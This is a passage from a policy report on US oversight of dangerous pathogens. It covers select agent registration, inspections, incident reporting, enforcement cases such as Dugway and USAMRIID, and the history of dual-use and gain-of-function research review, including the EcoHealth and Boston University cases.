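Suitability monitoring for Tier 1 agents is meant to fill this gap. Before granting access, the institution must assess whether the person is trustworthy and stable enough for the work, for example by contacting former employers and checking qualifications. It must then keep watching for problems. Staff must know how to report anything that could affect their own fitness or a colleague's, and the institution must have a way to evaluate reports and act on them.

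There is no national standard for who passes. One university may interview every applicant at length, while another relies mostly on references. APHIS evidently thought even the scope of the assessment was unclear, because it proposed clarifying it in January 2024.

A careful employer can find a false degree, an undisclosed dismissal or a recent arrest. Colleagues can notice threats, drinking, or a change in someone's behaviour after a divorce. Many of these signs matter for safety as well as security, since an exhausted or intoxicated person is dangerous around anthrax whatever their intentions.

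Hidden intent is much harder to detect. The National Research Council concluded in a 2009 study that no single assessment tool could screen out every potential terrorist, and it put more weight on a working culture in which people trust each other and speak up. The same year, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory panel, advised against a national reliability programme for everyone with access to select agents, because there was too little evidence that such programmes work to justify the burden.

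Much of the difficulty in screening staff is that very few of them are likely to be threats. Suppose that five of the 8,902 people with approval intended to misuse an agent, and that a test could identify four of them while wrongly flagging only 5 percent of everyone else. Such a test would be better than any now known, but it would still flag about 445 innocent people along with the four dangerous ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be a threat. Suspending them all would remove about 5 percent of the people with approval. An institution that investigated each one instead would have to rely on the same interviews and records as before.

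Monitoring may also lead people to hide problems. A scientist who expects to lose access after admitting to depression may not see a doctor, and a student may not want to report the professor who controls their career. Institutions can reduce this risk, though not remove it, by treating temporary withdrawal from the laboratory as ordinary medical leave.

On this evidence, suitability monitoring is worth having because it helps laboratories notice staff in difficulty, but it gives little assurance that nobody with access means harm. Measures such as accurate inventories and control of out-of-hours access limit what any one person can do unseen, and they don't depend on judging a colleague's intentions.

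### Restricted experiments

Even a registered laboratory with cleared staff and good plans needs separate approval for restricted experiments. The Federal Select Agent Program recognises three kinds.

**Drug resistance.** A laboratory needs approval to deliberately give a select agent drug resistance, or to select for it, if the agent is not known to acquire that trait naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. The rule protects treatments that doctors and vets rely on. For plant pathogens, it also covers resistance to chemicals, because farmers use sprays to control plant diseases.

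A laboratory needs approval to make synthetic or recombinant DNA that contains the genes for a select toxin if the toxin's LD50 (the dose that kills half of the animals exposed to it) is below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. Botulinum neurotoxin is the only toxin on HHS's part of the select agent list that meets this threshold.

**SARS chimeras.** Since 2021, a laboratory has needed approval to put the virulence factors of the 2003 SARS virus into the COVID-19 virus, or the reverse.

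Unlike most of the possession rules, the SARS rule lets the FSAP intervene before a select agent exists, because it requires approval for the experiment itself. A laboratory may hold the COVID-19 virus without registering, but the chimera would become a select agent as soon as it was made.

The laboratory applies by sending the FSAP a written request with supporting scientific information. The programme's scientists review the request and can consult the federal expert committees that also advise on the list. The FSAP may attach conditions to its approval and can later withdraw it.

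The ban covers both unapproved experiments and their products. A laboratory that goes ahead without permission is therefore still breaking the rules after it stops work, for as long as it keeps the new strain. The FSAP can suspend or revoke the laboratory's registration, refer the case for civil fines, or notify the FBI if it suspects a crime.

The Federal Select Agent Program received two requests in 2024 that met the definition of a restricted experiment. Both were for recombinant versions of botulinum neurotoxin, and it approved both. Such requests are rare compared with the 677 new or modified work objectives the programme approved that year. Two cases are too few to show that approval is a formality. Scientists who expect a refusal may never apply, and the figures don't show how often laboratories change their plans after talking to the programme.

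The category of restricted experiments is also tiny because none of its three kinds concerns making a pathogen spread more easily between people, cause more severe disease or infect a new species. A registered laboratory that planned to make a listed flu virus more transmissible would have to describe the work in its registration and get that description approved. But the increase in transmissibility would not make the work a restricted experiment, and the possession rules would not require anyone to weigh the work's benefits against the danger of the result.

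The drug resistance and toxin rules closely follow older provisions in the NIH guidelines on recombinant and synthetic genetic material. The NIH guidelines apply to microorganisms whether or not they are on the select agent list, but they bind an institution only if it takes NIH money or another funder requires them. The possession rules bind everyone, but they cover only select agents and the SARS chimeras.

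That reach matters because many registered entities are private. In the Federal Select Agent Program's summary of its 2024 figures, 17 percent were commercial companies and 5 percent were private non-profit organisations. A company that wants to make a select agent resistant to a drug needs the same approval as a university with a federal grant.

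## Working under registration: inspections, transfers, accidents and penalties

Registration brings continuing duties. If the hospital registers to study *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, it must get approval before the bacterium arrives, account for every stored vial, admit inspectors who may come without warning, and tell the government immediately if anything goes missing or escapes.

### Inspections

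In 2024 the FSAP carried out 196 inspections. The Federal Select Agent Program sorts them by their main purpose:

| Type | Purpose | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Check the parts of a registration most likely to have compliance problems | 141 |
| Renewal | Review the whole facility, typically every three years | 24 |
| Amendment | Check a change, such as a new laboratory room, before approving it | 15 |
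| Maximum containment | Review a level 4 laboratory | 9 |
| New registration | Check an applicant's site and documents | 5 |
| Compliance | Look into particular compliance issues | 2 |

Every registered entity should have at least one verification inspection between renewals, and the programme decided in February 2017 to make all these inspections unannounced. It aims to inspect level 4 laboratories every year. These details come from *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

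One or two inspectors can inspect a simple laboratory in a day, while a large complex may take ten inspectors a couple of weeks. They work from checklists based on the possession rules, the CDC and NIH biosafety manual, and the NIH guidelines. They read the entity's plans, training files and inventory records, walk through the laboratories and interview staff. Most of the laboratory representatives GAO spoke to said inspectors generally knew enough to judge compliance and the inspection reports were thorough and fair.

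After the visit, the inspectors decide which findings are violations and give each one a severity level. Programme leaders and lawyers may check that the interpretation matches earlier cases. The entity then receives a report, often with a list of corrections to make, and uploads proof that it has made them. The programme aims to issue the final report within 30 business days. If inspectors find an immediate threat to health or security, or a sign that the entity's whole system needs repair, the programme sends an "immediate action observation" within 10 business days.

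According to the Federal Select Agent Program, all 197 final inspection reports in 2024 met the target, taking an average of 16 business days, and four entities received a total of ten immediate action observations. In 2025 the program issued 164 final reports, 88 percent of them on time, with an average of 19 days. The government shutdown that began on 1 October and lasted 43 days caused 19 of the 20 late reports. Allowing for reports that crossed from one year into the next, the figures imply about 169 inspections in 2025. Two entities received an immediate action observation that year.

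These summaries show how quickly the programme writes to laboratories, but not the number or severity of ordinary violations, so an outsider can't tell from them whether laboratories are becoming safer.

### What inspectors spend their time on

Many of the experts and laboratory representatives GAO consulted in 2017 thought inspectors spent too much time counting vials and reading inventory records. Some laboratories complained of slow checks to confirm that "Rob" in one record was "Robert" in another. Experts said these inventory checks did little to prevent theft, because someone could take a little material from a vial and grow more elsewhere without changing the count.

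The experts generally agreed that the programme had put security ahead of safety, which reflects its origin in the plague and anthrax cases. But laboratories had reported no thefts since reporting became mandatory in 2003, while the serious incidents of 2014 and 2015 were all safety failures. Some experts thought the programme's lack of attention to whether laboratory procedures worked may have contributed to those incidents.

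Senior APHIS officials replied that the programme had a mandate to focus on security and could lose sight of its original goals if it moved too far towards safety. They also said that inspectors can easily see whether a door has a lock, but find it much harder to measure how safely staff carry out a procedure. The programme's position was that laboratories, not inspectors, are responsible for validating laboratory procedures.

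The officials were right that locks are easier to check, and that is also a reason for caution about inspection results. A laboratory can pass every check an inspector can make in a week and still have a procedure that fails one time in fifty.

GAO recommended that the programme identify the riskiest activities and focus inspections on them. When GAO closed the recommendation, it noted that by September 2020 the programme was using two scores to schedule inspections. One score reflects the entity's size and the agents it holds, and the other reflects its past violations. Both scores rate the entity rather than the activity, so a small laboratory with a clean record could still score low even if one of its procedures was unreliable.

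### Moving an agent

To get back the culture it sent away before registering, the hospital needs approval for a new transfer:

1. The two laboratories submit a transfer request, APHIS/CDC Form 2.
2. The FSAP checks that the recipient's certificate covers the agent. If it approves the transfer, the laboratories have 30 days to complete it.
3. The sender packs and ships the agent under the separate federal rules for transporting hazardous material.
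4. The hospital confirms receipt within two business days. It must alert the FSAP immediately if the package is more than 48 hours late, or so damaged that something may have escaped.

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 231 transfers, down from 463 in 2015. Laboratories cancelled 47 of the 2024 transfers before shipping anything. Unregistered senders accounted for 75 of the 2024 approvals, of which 53 were imports and 22 followed a diagnosis like the hospital's.

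Advance approval works only if the sender knows what is in the package, because a laboratory that believes its anthrax is dead has no reason to ask permission to ship it. In November 2016 the Department of Homeland Security discovered that a private laboratory had repeatedly sent a toxic form of ricin to one of the department's training centres since 2011. According to GAO, the shipments were inadvertent, and nobody died or became seriously ill.

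### Keeping count

A registered entity must keep an accurate inventory of the select agents it holds in long-term storage, recording what each agent is, where it came from, where it is stored, and who removed or returned it and when. It must also log who enters the areas where select agents are kept, and keep these records for three years.

An inventory works better for a toxin than for a living organism. If a laboratory has 500 milligrams of ricin on Monday and 400 on Tuesday, someone has to explain the difference. For bacteria, a count of vials is much less informative, but it still shows whether a whole container has disappeared. An inventory also prevents the forgotten vials that laboratories keep finding in old freezers. The best-known forgotten vials contained smallpox and were decades old when they turned up in July 2014 in a storage room of a Food and Drug Administration laboratory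 on the NIH campus.

### Reporting a theft, loss or release

Theft means someone took an agent without authority, and loss means the laboratory cannot account for it. A release is an agent's escape past its primary containment barriers, or any event that exposes a worker to it. A bite from an infected animal, a needlestick, a torn glove or a spill outside a safety cabinet can all count as releases.

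The laboratory must notify CDC or APHIS immediately by telephone, fax or email. Registered laboratories can also use the programme's online system. For a theft or loss, the laboratory must report how much is missing, when and where it disappeared, and which law enforcement agencies it has told, according to the copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. A full report on Form 3 is due within seven calendar days of the discovery, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. Thefts and losses must be reported even if the material is later found. The duty also covers unregistered laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample.

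In 2024 the programme received no reports of theft and nine of losses. One entity recovered its missing material. The programme attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping errors, such as failing to update the inventory after using or destroying a vial. It also received 273 reports of releases, none of which led to illness, death or spread outside a laboratory.

Unregistered laboratories, mainly those that test samples from patients and animals rather than do research on select agents, submitted 190 of the 273 reports. In a typical case, a technician works on a sample at an open bench before anyone knows that it contains a select agent. Registered entities submitted the other 83, about one for every three entities. The Federal Select Agent Program agreed with the laboratories that 42 releases carried little or no risk of exposure. After most of the others, laboratories offered medical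 monitoring or treatment to 945 people, of whom 876 worked at unregistered laboratories.

The total has risen since 2018, the year covered by a programme report that the advocacy group Judicial Watch has quoted.

| Reports received | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 8 | 9 |
| Releases, registered entities | 66 | 83 |
| Releases, unregistered laboratories | 127 | 190 |

An increase in reported releases could mean more accidents, more samples tested or more willingness to report, and the totals don't show which. *Brucella* came off the list in January 2025, so a hospital technician breathing it in no longer has to be counted. The next figures could therefore fall sharply even if laboratories are no safer.

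The programme also says that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003. That is a good record, but it covers only regulated agents and strains. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died of plague after working with a weakened strain of the bacterium. His death does not contradict the programme's statement, because that strain was excluded from the possession rules.

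### What self-reporting misses

A laboratory can report only the accidents it notices. It will notice a needlestick but may miss a leaking seal or a batch of bacteria that survived treatment. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how many times between 2003 and 2015 laboratories had tried and failed to inactivate a pathogen.

Some staff also have reasons to keep quiet. A report can bring inspectors, delay an experiment and embarrass a senior scientist, while an exposure that makes nobody ill may never be discovered. Federal inspectors general run confidential reporting systems for people who don't want to report through their employer, but these have received no more than five reports a year since 2015. Reporting requirements also don't help detect a laboratory that never told the government it existed, like the one discovered in Reedley, California.

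The figures are therefore most reliable for events that are hard to overlook, and they probably understate the rest by an unknown amount. Even an incomplete count is still worth collecting, because it can show which kinds of accident keep happening.

### From a corrective plan to prosecution

When an inspection or a report reveals a serious breach, the FSAP has several options. It can use more than one at once and does not have to start with the mildest.

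| Measure | When it applies | Use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | Serious or repeated problems that pose no imminent danger | Two entities, one of them new |
| Suspension of all or part of a registration | A danger to health, safety or farm products | None |
| Revocation | The gravest cases, or an entity that can't or won't comply | None |
| Referral for investigation and a possible civil fine | Serious non-compliance | One entity, over its inventory and records |
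| Notice to the FBI | Thefts, losses, other security problems and possible crimes | 14 matters |

A corrective action plan is voluntary. The entity proposes what it will fix and by when, and the programme gives technical help and monitors progress. One of the two entities on a plan in 2024 had started its plan in 2020. An entity that declines a plan has 30 days to fix the problems, after which it risks suspension or revocation of its registration.

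A suspension lasts until the entity has dealt with the problem. If the problem is confined to one building or team, the programme can suspend only that building or team. An entity has 30 days to appeal against a suspension or revocation.

The FSAP refers cases to the HHS inspector general, to APHIS's investigators or, if the laboratory belongs to another federal department, to that department's own inspector general. It does not impose fines itself. The 2002 Bioterrorism Act set the maximum fine at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, and the government adjusts both for inflation. Since 2015, the programme has referred between zero and seven entities a year to the HHS inspector general or APHIS.

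The FBI and prosecutors handle criminal cases. A notice to the FBI usually does not mean anyone suspects a crime. Nine of the 14 notices in 2024 concerned the losses described above, and the others included reports of a suspected phishing email and a trespasser who never reached a registered room.

### Texas A&M, 2006 to 2008

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University became infected with *Brucella* while cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne bacteria. She was not approved to work with *Brucella*, and doctors took about two months to identify her illness. The university then failed to report the infection for a year.

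It came to light because the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, requested the university's records under Texas law. The group also obtained test results suggesting that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. CDC stopped all of the university's select agent work in June 2007, and its inspectors later found unapproved experiments, unauthorised access and missing vials.

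In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty in the programme's history. It also had to rebuild its safety programme before resuming work. The case shows that incidents can go unreported despite a legal duty to report them, even when the injured person has been diagnosed.

### CDC's own laboratories, 2014

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria to kill them and passed the samples to colleagues in laboratories with less protection. Nobody had validated the procedure for that purpose, and some of the bacteria may have survived. Staff discovered the mistake when they saw growth on test plates left in an incubator several days longer than planned. Dozens of people may have been exposed. Many took antibiotics, and none became ill.

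In the other accident, a few months earlier, a CDC influenza laboratory contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the highly dangerous H5N1 and sent it to a USDA poultry laboratory, where chickens unexpectedly died. USDA scientists traced the cause and told the influenza laboratory in May, but its staff did not tell CDC's leaders until July, about six weeks later.

On 11 July CDC announced that it had stopped shipping high-hazard biological material, pending a review. It also created a senior post for laboratory safety. APHIS led the investigation of the anthrax accident because CDC would otherwise have been investigating itself. On 16 July GAO released a statement that called oversight of high-containment laboratories fragmented and self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

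### Dugway, 2015

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, produced anthrax samples for other laboratories to use in developing tests and equipment. It irradiated the spores to kill them, then checked a portion for growth before shipping. The irradiation sometimes left spores alive, and the check was not sensitive enough to detect them.

In May 2015 a private company in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that was supposed to be dead, and reported it. The Defense Department then discovered that Dugway had been sending live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories around the world for 12 years. GAO found no record of anyone falling ill.

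The department halted shipments and investigated the laboratory's management. In January 2017, CDC and APHIS added the requirements for validating inactivation procedures to the possession rules. The Dugway case led to a lasting change in the rules for everyone, while the changes after Texas A&M mostly affected one university.

### Fort Detrick, 2019

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), where Bruce Ivins had worked, lost the use of its steam plant for sterilising wastewater after a flood in May 2018. It switched to a chemical system, which developed leaks and mechanical problems. CDC inspectors visited in June 2019 and found that staff were not consistently following containment procedures in the level 3 and level 4 laboratories, and that the wastewater system was inadequate.

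CDC suspended the registration of the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in July 2019, halting work on Ebola, plague and other agents. The Army said nothing dangerous had escaped from the laboratories. After repairs and retraining, the institute resumed some work in November and regained its full registration in March 2020.

USAMRIID is the only case here in which an inspection led directly to the sanction. The others came to light through a records request, a forgotten plate, dead chickens and an alert customer. In three of the accidents, staff believed that the material was safe or was something else, so stricter background checks and better locks would not have helped. Independent tests of what leaves a laboratory would have been more likely to help.

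Suspending USAMRIID also interrupted defence research for months, and that kind of disruption gives a regulator reason to hesitate. CDC did it anyway, which suggests that it will use its power to suspend even against a large government laboratory. But USAMRIID belongs to the Army, so the case does not show whether CDC would suspend one of its own laboratories.

### Can an agency inspect itself?

CDC and APHIS both run laboratories that work with select agents, so each regulates some of its own laboratories. In 2017, GAO reviewed the programme against five tests of good oversight, including independence, and concluded that it was not structurally separate from all the laboratories it inspected. Several of the outside experts GAO consulted saw a conflict of interest.

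The agencies had already tried to reduce the problem. In 2003 CDC moved its part of the programme to an office that had no registered laboratories, and APHIS later changed its own reporting lines. Under a 2012 agreement, APHIS was to provide the lead inspector for CDC's laboratories, and a 2015 amendment gave CDC the lead for USDA's. But GAO found that after the amendment APHIS had led inspections of at least three USDA laboratories, including one that APHIS owned. APHIS officials said they had overlooked the amendment.

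Programme officials defended the arrangement, saying that inspectors can ask CDC or APHIS scientists about unfamiliar techniques and that the programme can draw on its parent agencies for extra money and administrative help. CDC officials added that being in an emergency response office had let them react quickly to the Dugway shipments. CDC also had not identified structural independence as a key concern in its own agency-wide risk assessment.

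HHS and USDA agreed with all 11 of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has since closed them all as implemented. Since December 2017, a joint procedure has required CDC to lead inspections of APHIS laboratories and APHIS to lead inspections of CDC laboratories. An external review in 2019 made eight further recommendations on independence, and the programme had acted on several by September 2020.

These changes make it harder for an agency to go easy on its own staff, but they leave the programme inside CDC and APHIS, and each agency knows that the other will inspect it. Great Britain avoids this by giving oversight to a separate health and safety regulator. That approach probably suits a country that can hire enough specialists outside its research agencies, and the American officials reasonably warn that separation could reduce access to expertise. GAO found gaps in the programme's staffing and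 training even with CDC and APHIS scientists close at hand.

### What the rules cost research

The programme's budget is modest. In fiscal year 2016, CDC spent about $21 million on it and APHIS about $5.5 million, together roughly $96,000 for each of the 276 entities then registered. Laboratories bear the larger cost, paying for guards, alarms, paperwork and staff time.

In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias and colleagues tried to measure how the laws of 2001 and 2002 affected science. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, using published papers, authors' names and institutions, and US research funding. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

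By most measures the two fields grew after 2002, with more papers appearing each year, more scientists entering, and more institutions working together. Work did not concentrate in a few institutions that could afford to comply, although the researchers had expected it to. They did find two harmful effects, faster turnover of authors than in the *Klebsiella* literature and far fewer papers per million dollars of funding. Measured by funding per paper, research on the two agents became roughly two to five times as expensive.

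This is not a reliable measure of how much the rules hindered research, because Congress greatly increased spending on biodefence at the same time, after the anthrax letters. Much of the new money probably paid for buildings, equipment and vaccine development, which produce few papers at first. Each extra dollar is also likely to achieve less when a field's funding rises suddenly. The *Klebsiella* comparison accounts for changes across microbiology, but not for a boom that affected only biodefence. Counting papers also ignores how useful they are.

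The study therefore gives good evidence that the rules did not stop research on anthrax and Ebola, but weak evidence of how much they added to its cost. Research on both agents had generous funding to offset the burden. The complaints about the listing of *Brucella* suggest that registration may be harder on fields without such funding.

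## How experiments were reviewed from 2012 to 2025

The possession rules do not cover most work with unlisted pathogens. Except for the restricted experiments, the rules do not require anyone to assess what a study might create even when it uses listed pathogens, and they do not limit publication of the results.

A longer list would not solve this, and it could hinder the response to an outbreak. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), HHS officials said listing the COVID-19 virus would have imposed extra reporting and inspections on clinics that were testing and treating patients. The law lets HHS waive those requirements in an emergency, but for no more than 60 days.

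### The Fink Report

In 2004 the National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink Report after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. Officials had worried since the anthrax letters that terrorists could use some published biology papers as instructions. One paper, from 2001, described a mousepox virus that could overcome vaccination. Mousepox does not infect people, but readers feared that the same approach might work on smallpox, a related virus.

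The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began. They would:

- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- help a pathogen spread
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape detection
- help someone turn a pathogen or toxin into a weapon.

The list describes results an experiment might achieve, whereas the select agent list names organisms. Biosecurity specialists nicknamed these results the "Seven Deadly Sins", according to *Risky Research* (Parker, 2024), a statement to a Senate committee by a former commander of the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick.

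The committee also asked for a federal advisory board, and the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005. The board proposed a review system in 2007, but experts could not agree on a definition of the research it should cover. Wolinetz, who later helped run the board, recalled that every definition either covered too many harmless studies or left out some risky ones. The government still had no policy when the board received two papers on bird flu in 2011.

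### The two bird flu studies

H5N1 bird flu had by then infected several hundred people, mostly through contact with poultry, and killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person. Two NIH-funded teams, one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the other by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus University in the Netherlands, tested whether altered forms of the virus could spread through the air between mammals. Both found that they could in ferrets, which researchers often use to study flu because a ferret's airways resemble a person's.

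The advisory board read the papers before publication and, for the first time, recommended against publishing research in full. It reversed its position in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year.

At first the argument was mainly about publication. Senator Joe Lieberman warned that the papers could offer a blueprint for a biological weapon, while many scientists replied that others can't check a result without knowing how the authors obtained it. Withholding details also raised legal problems, because unpublished research can lose its exemption from export controls, and open records laws may force its release anyway. Publication was also a late stage to intervene, because the government had already paid for the work and the viruses already existed by the time the board saw the papers.

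Supporters of the research say it shows health agencies which changes to look for in wild viruses. Two publications that GAO reviewed for *High Risk Research* (2026) credited the ferret studies with identifying types of mutation that could let H5N1 evolve naturally into an airborne human virus. That knowledge is useful now because H5N1 has since spread among American dairy cattle and, by December 2025, had infected 41 people exposed to commercial dairy herds. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters also argue that safer methods can suggest that a natural virus might cause a pandemic, but only this kind of experiment can prove it.

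Critics answer that a mutation found in a laboratory may never occur in nature, and that companies develop vaccines against the viruses people catch. They would rather fund vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, or experiments on weakened strains. Above all, they object that an escaped virus could harm millions of people who had no say in the experiment.

Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said that such research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, although one of the seven thought the advances were only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether the research had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a benefit. Some of the publications GAO read counted any finding that later work drew on, while others counted only research that led directly to a product.

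The risk is also hard to measure. Almost all the experts and publications agreed that an accident or theft could have grave consequences, but no publication identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this research. No one keeps a complete record of laboratory accidents, so estimates of how often a virus might escape rest on partial data. There is fairly strong evidence that these studies taught scientists something, but only weak evidence that they have protected anyone. Without a better estimate of the risk, it is hard to judge whether that knowledge is worth a small chance of a pandemic.

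### The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014

The White House issued its first policy on dual use research of concern in March 2012, while the argument over the papers continued. It required federal agencies to look for such research among the projects they funded. A second policy, in 2014, gave universities and other institutions a role in the review.

Both policies covered a project only if it used one of 15 listed agents and was likely to produce one of seven kinds of result, similar to those in the Fink Report. All 15 were already select agents. They included H5N1 and *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, the bacterium in the hospital example, but not the viruses that cause SARS or MERS, a related disease that is often fatal.

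Under the 2014 policy, a university scientist who wanted to study drug resistance in *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, for example, had to tell the university. An institutional review entity, which at most universities was the existing biosafety committee, then decided whether someone could directly misuse the results to cause serious harm. If so, the university wrote a plan to reduce the risk, which could include changing the experiment, adding security or taking care over publication. The agency funding the work had to approve the plan. Twice a year, agencies sent the White House a list of such projects.

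Wolinetz wrote that the policy was never designed to stop experiments. In her view, its main achievement was to make scientists and institutions think about the risks of what they might discover, as well as the risk of infection or theft. It also allowed what she called "checkbox compliance", because anyone working with a pathogen outside its list of fifteen agents could ignore it. NIH learned at a 2017 workshop that some institutions also reviewed work with agents that weren't on the list.

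The 2014 policy had one strength that its successors lacked. If an institution took federal money for life sciences research, the policy applied to all its research with the 15 agents, including projects funded by companies or charities.

### The funding pause

Accidents with anthrax, H5N1 and forgotten smallpox vials at federal laboratories in the summer of 2014 shifted the debate from whether to publish such research to whether to do it. In October the government paused funding for gain-of-function research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease.

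NIH identified 21 projects among its grants and contracts that contained such experiments. Its infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions. Researchers could ask for an exemption if the work met an urgent public health need, and some of the first exemptions went to studies developing laboratory animals for MERS research. When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the agency had exempted ten of the 21 projects. The number of exemptions suggests that the pause had covered a good deal of work that the government wanted to continue.

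During the pause, NIH commissioned a risk and benefit study of about 1,100 pages from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. Gryphon mainly estimated how much worse an outbreak might be if an altered virus escaped instead of a natural one. This approach avoided estimating the absolute chance of an escape, for which there was too little data on accidents and human error. Some researchers doubted that any such study could reliably show whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Others pointed out that engineers and regulators in many fields assess risks with incomplete data.

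In its May 2016 report, which drew on Gryphon's work, the advisory board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra review: work that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The board also urged the government to consider ways to oversee such research by US companies and laboratories, regardless of who funded it. The government adopted extra review only for research it funded.

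### P3CO and its three projects

The White House published guidance in January 2017 that asked each department to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. HHS, which had reviewed some H5N1 proposals this way since 2013, was the only department to set up a process in response. Its framework of December 2017, known as P3CO, worked as follows:

1. A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review. If the funding agency was considering paying for it, agency staff checked whether it was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen.
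2. If it was, the agency referred the proposal to a review group of officials from across HHS with expertise in science, security, public health and other fields.
3. The group judged it against eight criteria. Among other things, the benefits had to justify the risks, no safer method could answer the question equally well, and the laboratory had to be able to do the work safely.
4. The group made a recommendation, which did not bind the agency.
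5. The agency decided whether to fund the work and on what conditions, then reported its decision to the group and the White House.

The framework left out pathogens found in nature, however dangerous, along with disease surveillance and work to develop or produce vaccines.

By September 2022 the group had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza and all from NIH's infectious disease institute. Two were bird flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 and halted during the pause. The group reviewed them in 2018, and NIH allowed both to continue. The group found the third acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers revised it to use methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

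The third case supports early review, because the project went ahead without its most dangerous part. But three proposals in nearly five years is surprisingly few. Such research may be rare, as people who thought the existing policies were adequate argued. Parker suspected instead that agencies were failing to recognise it, partly because the framework came with no detailed guidance or extra resources.

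GAO found that HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, which gave some reason to take that suspicion seriously. One official might refer a proposal only if it was likely to produce a more dangerous virus, while another might refer it if that was a realistic possibility. GAO concluded that HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should, and recommended in January 2023 that HHS write a standard. It also asked HHS to publish more about who conducted the reviews and how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not written the standard or published the additional information.

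Outsiders could not check the screening because HHS did not publish its assessments or say how many proposals researchers had withdrawn after referral. The secrecy was partly due to the timing of the reviews, which took place before funding, when agencies keep proposals confidential to protect applicants' ideas. The public can see least at this stage, but it is also when the government has the most influence over an experiment.

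### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

The best-known test of this screening was a project that never reached the review group. In 2014 NIH gave a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. As part of the work, researchers there tested whether hybrids of different bat coronaviruses could infect human cells.

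NIH decided that the project fell outside both the 2014 pause and P3CO. Defenders of that decision say the hybrids gained no new ability, because the original virus could already infect human cells. Critics say nobody could know beforehand how a hybrid would behave, so NIH should have treated the work as covered. P3CO's definition supported NIH's decision, because it covered enhancing pathogens that could already cause a pandemic, and nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people. But a definition that depends on the starting virus can exclude experiments that make a harmless virus dangerous.

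NIH was concerned enough to add a grant condition requiring EcoHealth to stop the experiment and tell NIH if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker than mice infected with the original virus, and that EcoHealth had not reported this immediately as the grant required. EcoHealth disputed that, saying it had described the results in a 2018 progress report.

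EcoHealth Alliance's next annual report was due in 2019. NIH did not follow up until nearly two years after the deadline, according to Bloomberg Law's *NIH Negligent in Canceled Wuhan Coronavirus Grant, Watchdog Says* (2023). *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the HHS inspector general, faulted both organisations for missing opportunities to oversee the research and questioned $89,171 of the spending.

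NIH had ended EcoHealth's grant in 2020, soon after President Trump said that the COVID-19 virus could have come from the Wuhan institute. According to the news brief *NIH oversight of EcoHealth grant rapped*, the auditors found that NIH had given no valid reason for ending the grant and had not told EcoHealth how to appeal. NIH had acted more slowly on a missing report, although that was a clear breach. In January 2025, HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

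The condition on growth was sensible because it gave the researchers a measurable point at which to stop and did not require anyone to predict the result correctly. But it relied on the researchers to report promptly and on NIH to notice if they did not. Such a condition depends on good monitoring, especially when the laboratory is in a country where American inspectors have no right of entry.

None of this shows where COVID-19 came from, and the failures of screening and reporting were real whatever its origin. NIH told Congress that the viruses studied under the grant were too genetically distant from the COVID-19 virus to have become it. That does not rule out an accident involving some other virus. In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the pandemic probably began with a laboratory or research-related accident, while the Democratic minority said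 that a natural origin and an accident both remained plausible.

### Boston University and the duty to tell

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid of the Omicron variant and an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80 percent of infected mice. Omicron alone made the mice only mildly ill, and the early strain killed all of them. Newspapers reported that the university had created a deadlier form of Omicron, and the university replied that it had made the early strain less deadly. Both descriptions were accurate. A rule about "enhanced" pathogens has to specify which virus the new one should be compared with, or reviewers can reach opposite conclusions.

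The university and NIH's infectious disease institute also disagreed about whether the university should have told the institute about the experiment beforehand. The paper acknowledged grants from the institute. An official there said she had learned of the experiment from news reports and would have wanted to discuss it. The university said it had no duty to report the experiment because it had paid for it itself and had used the grants only to develop tools and techniques. The university's biosafety committee and Boston's public health agency had both approved the work.

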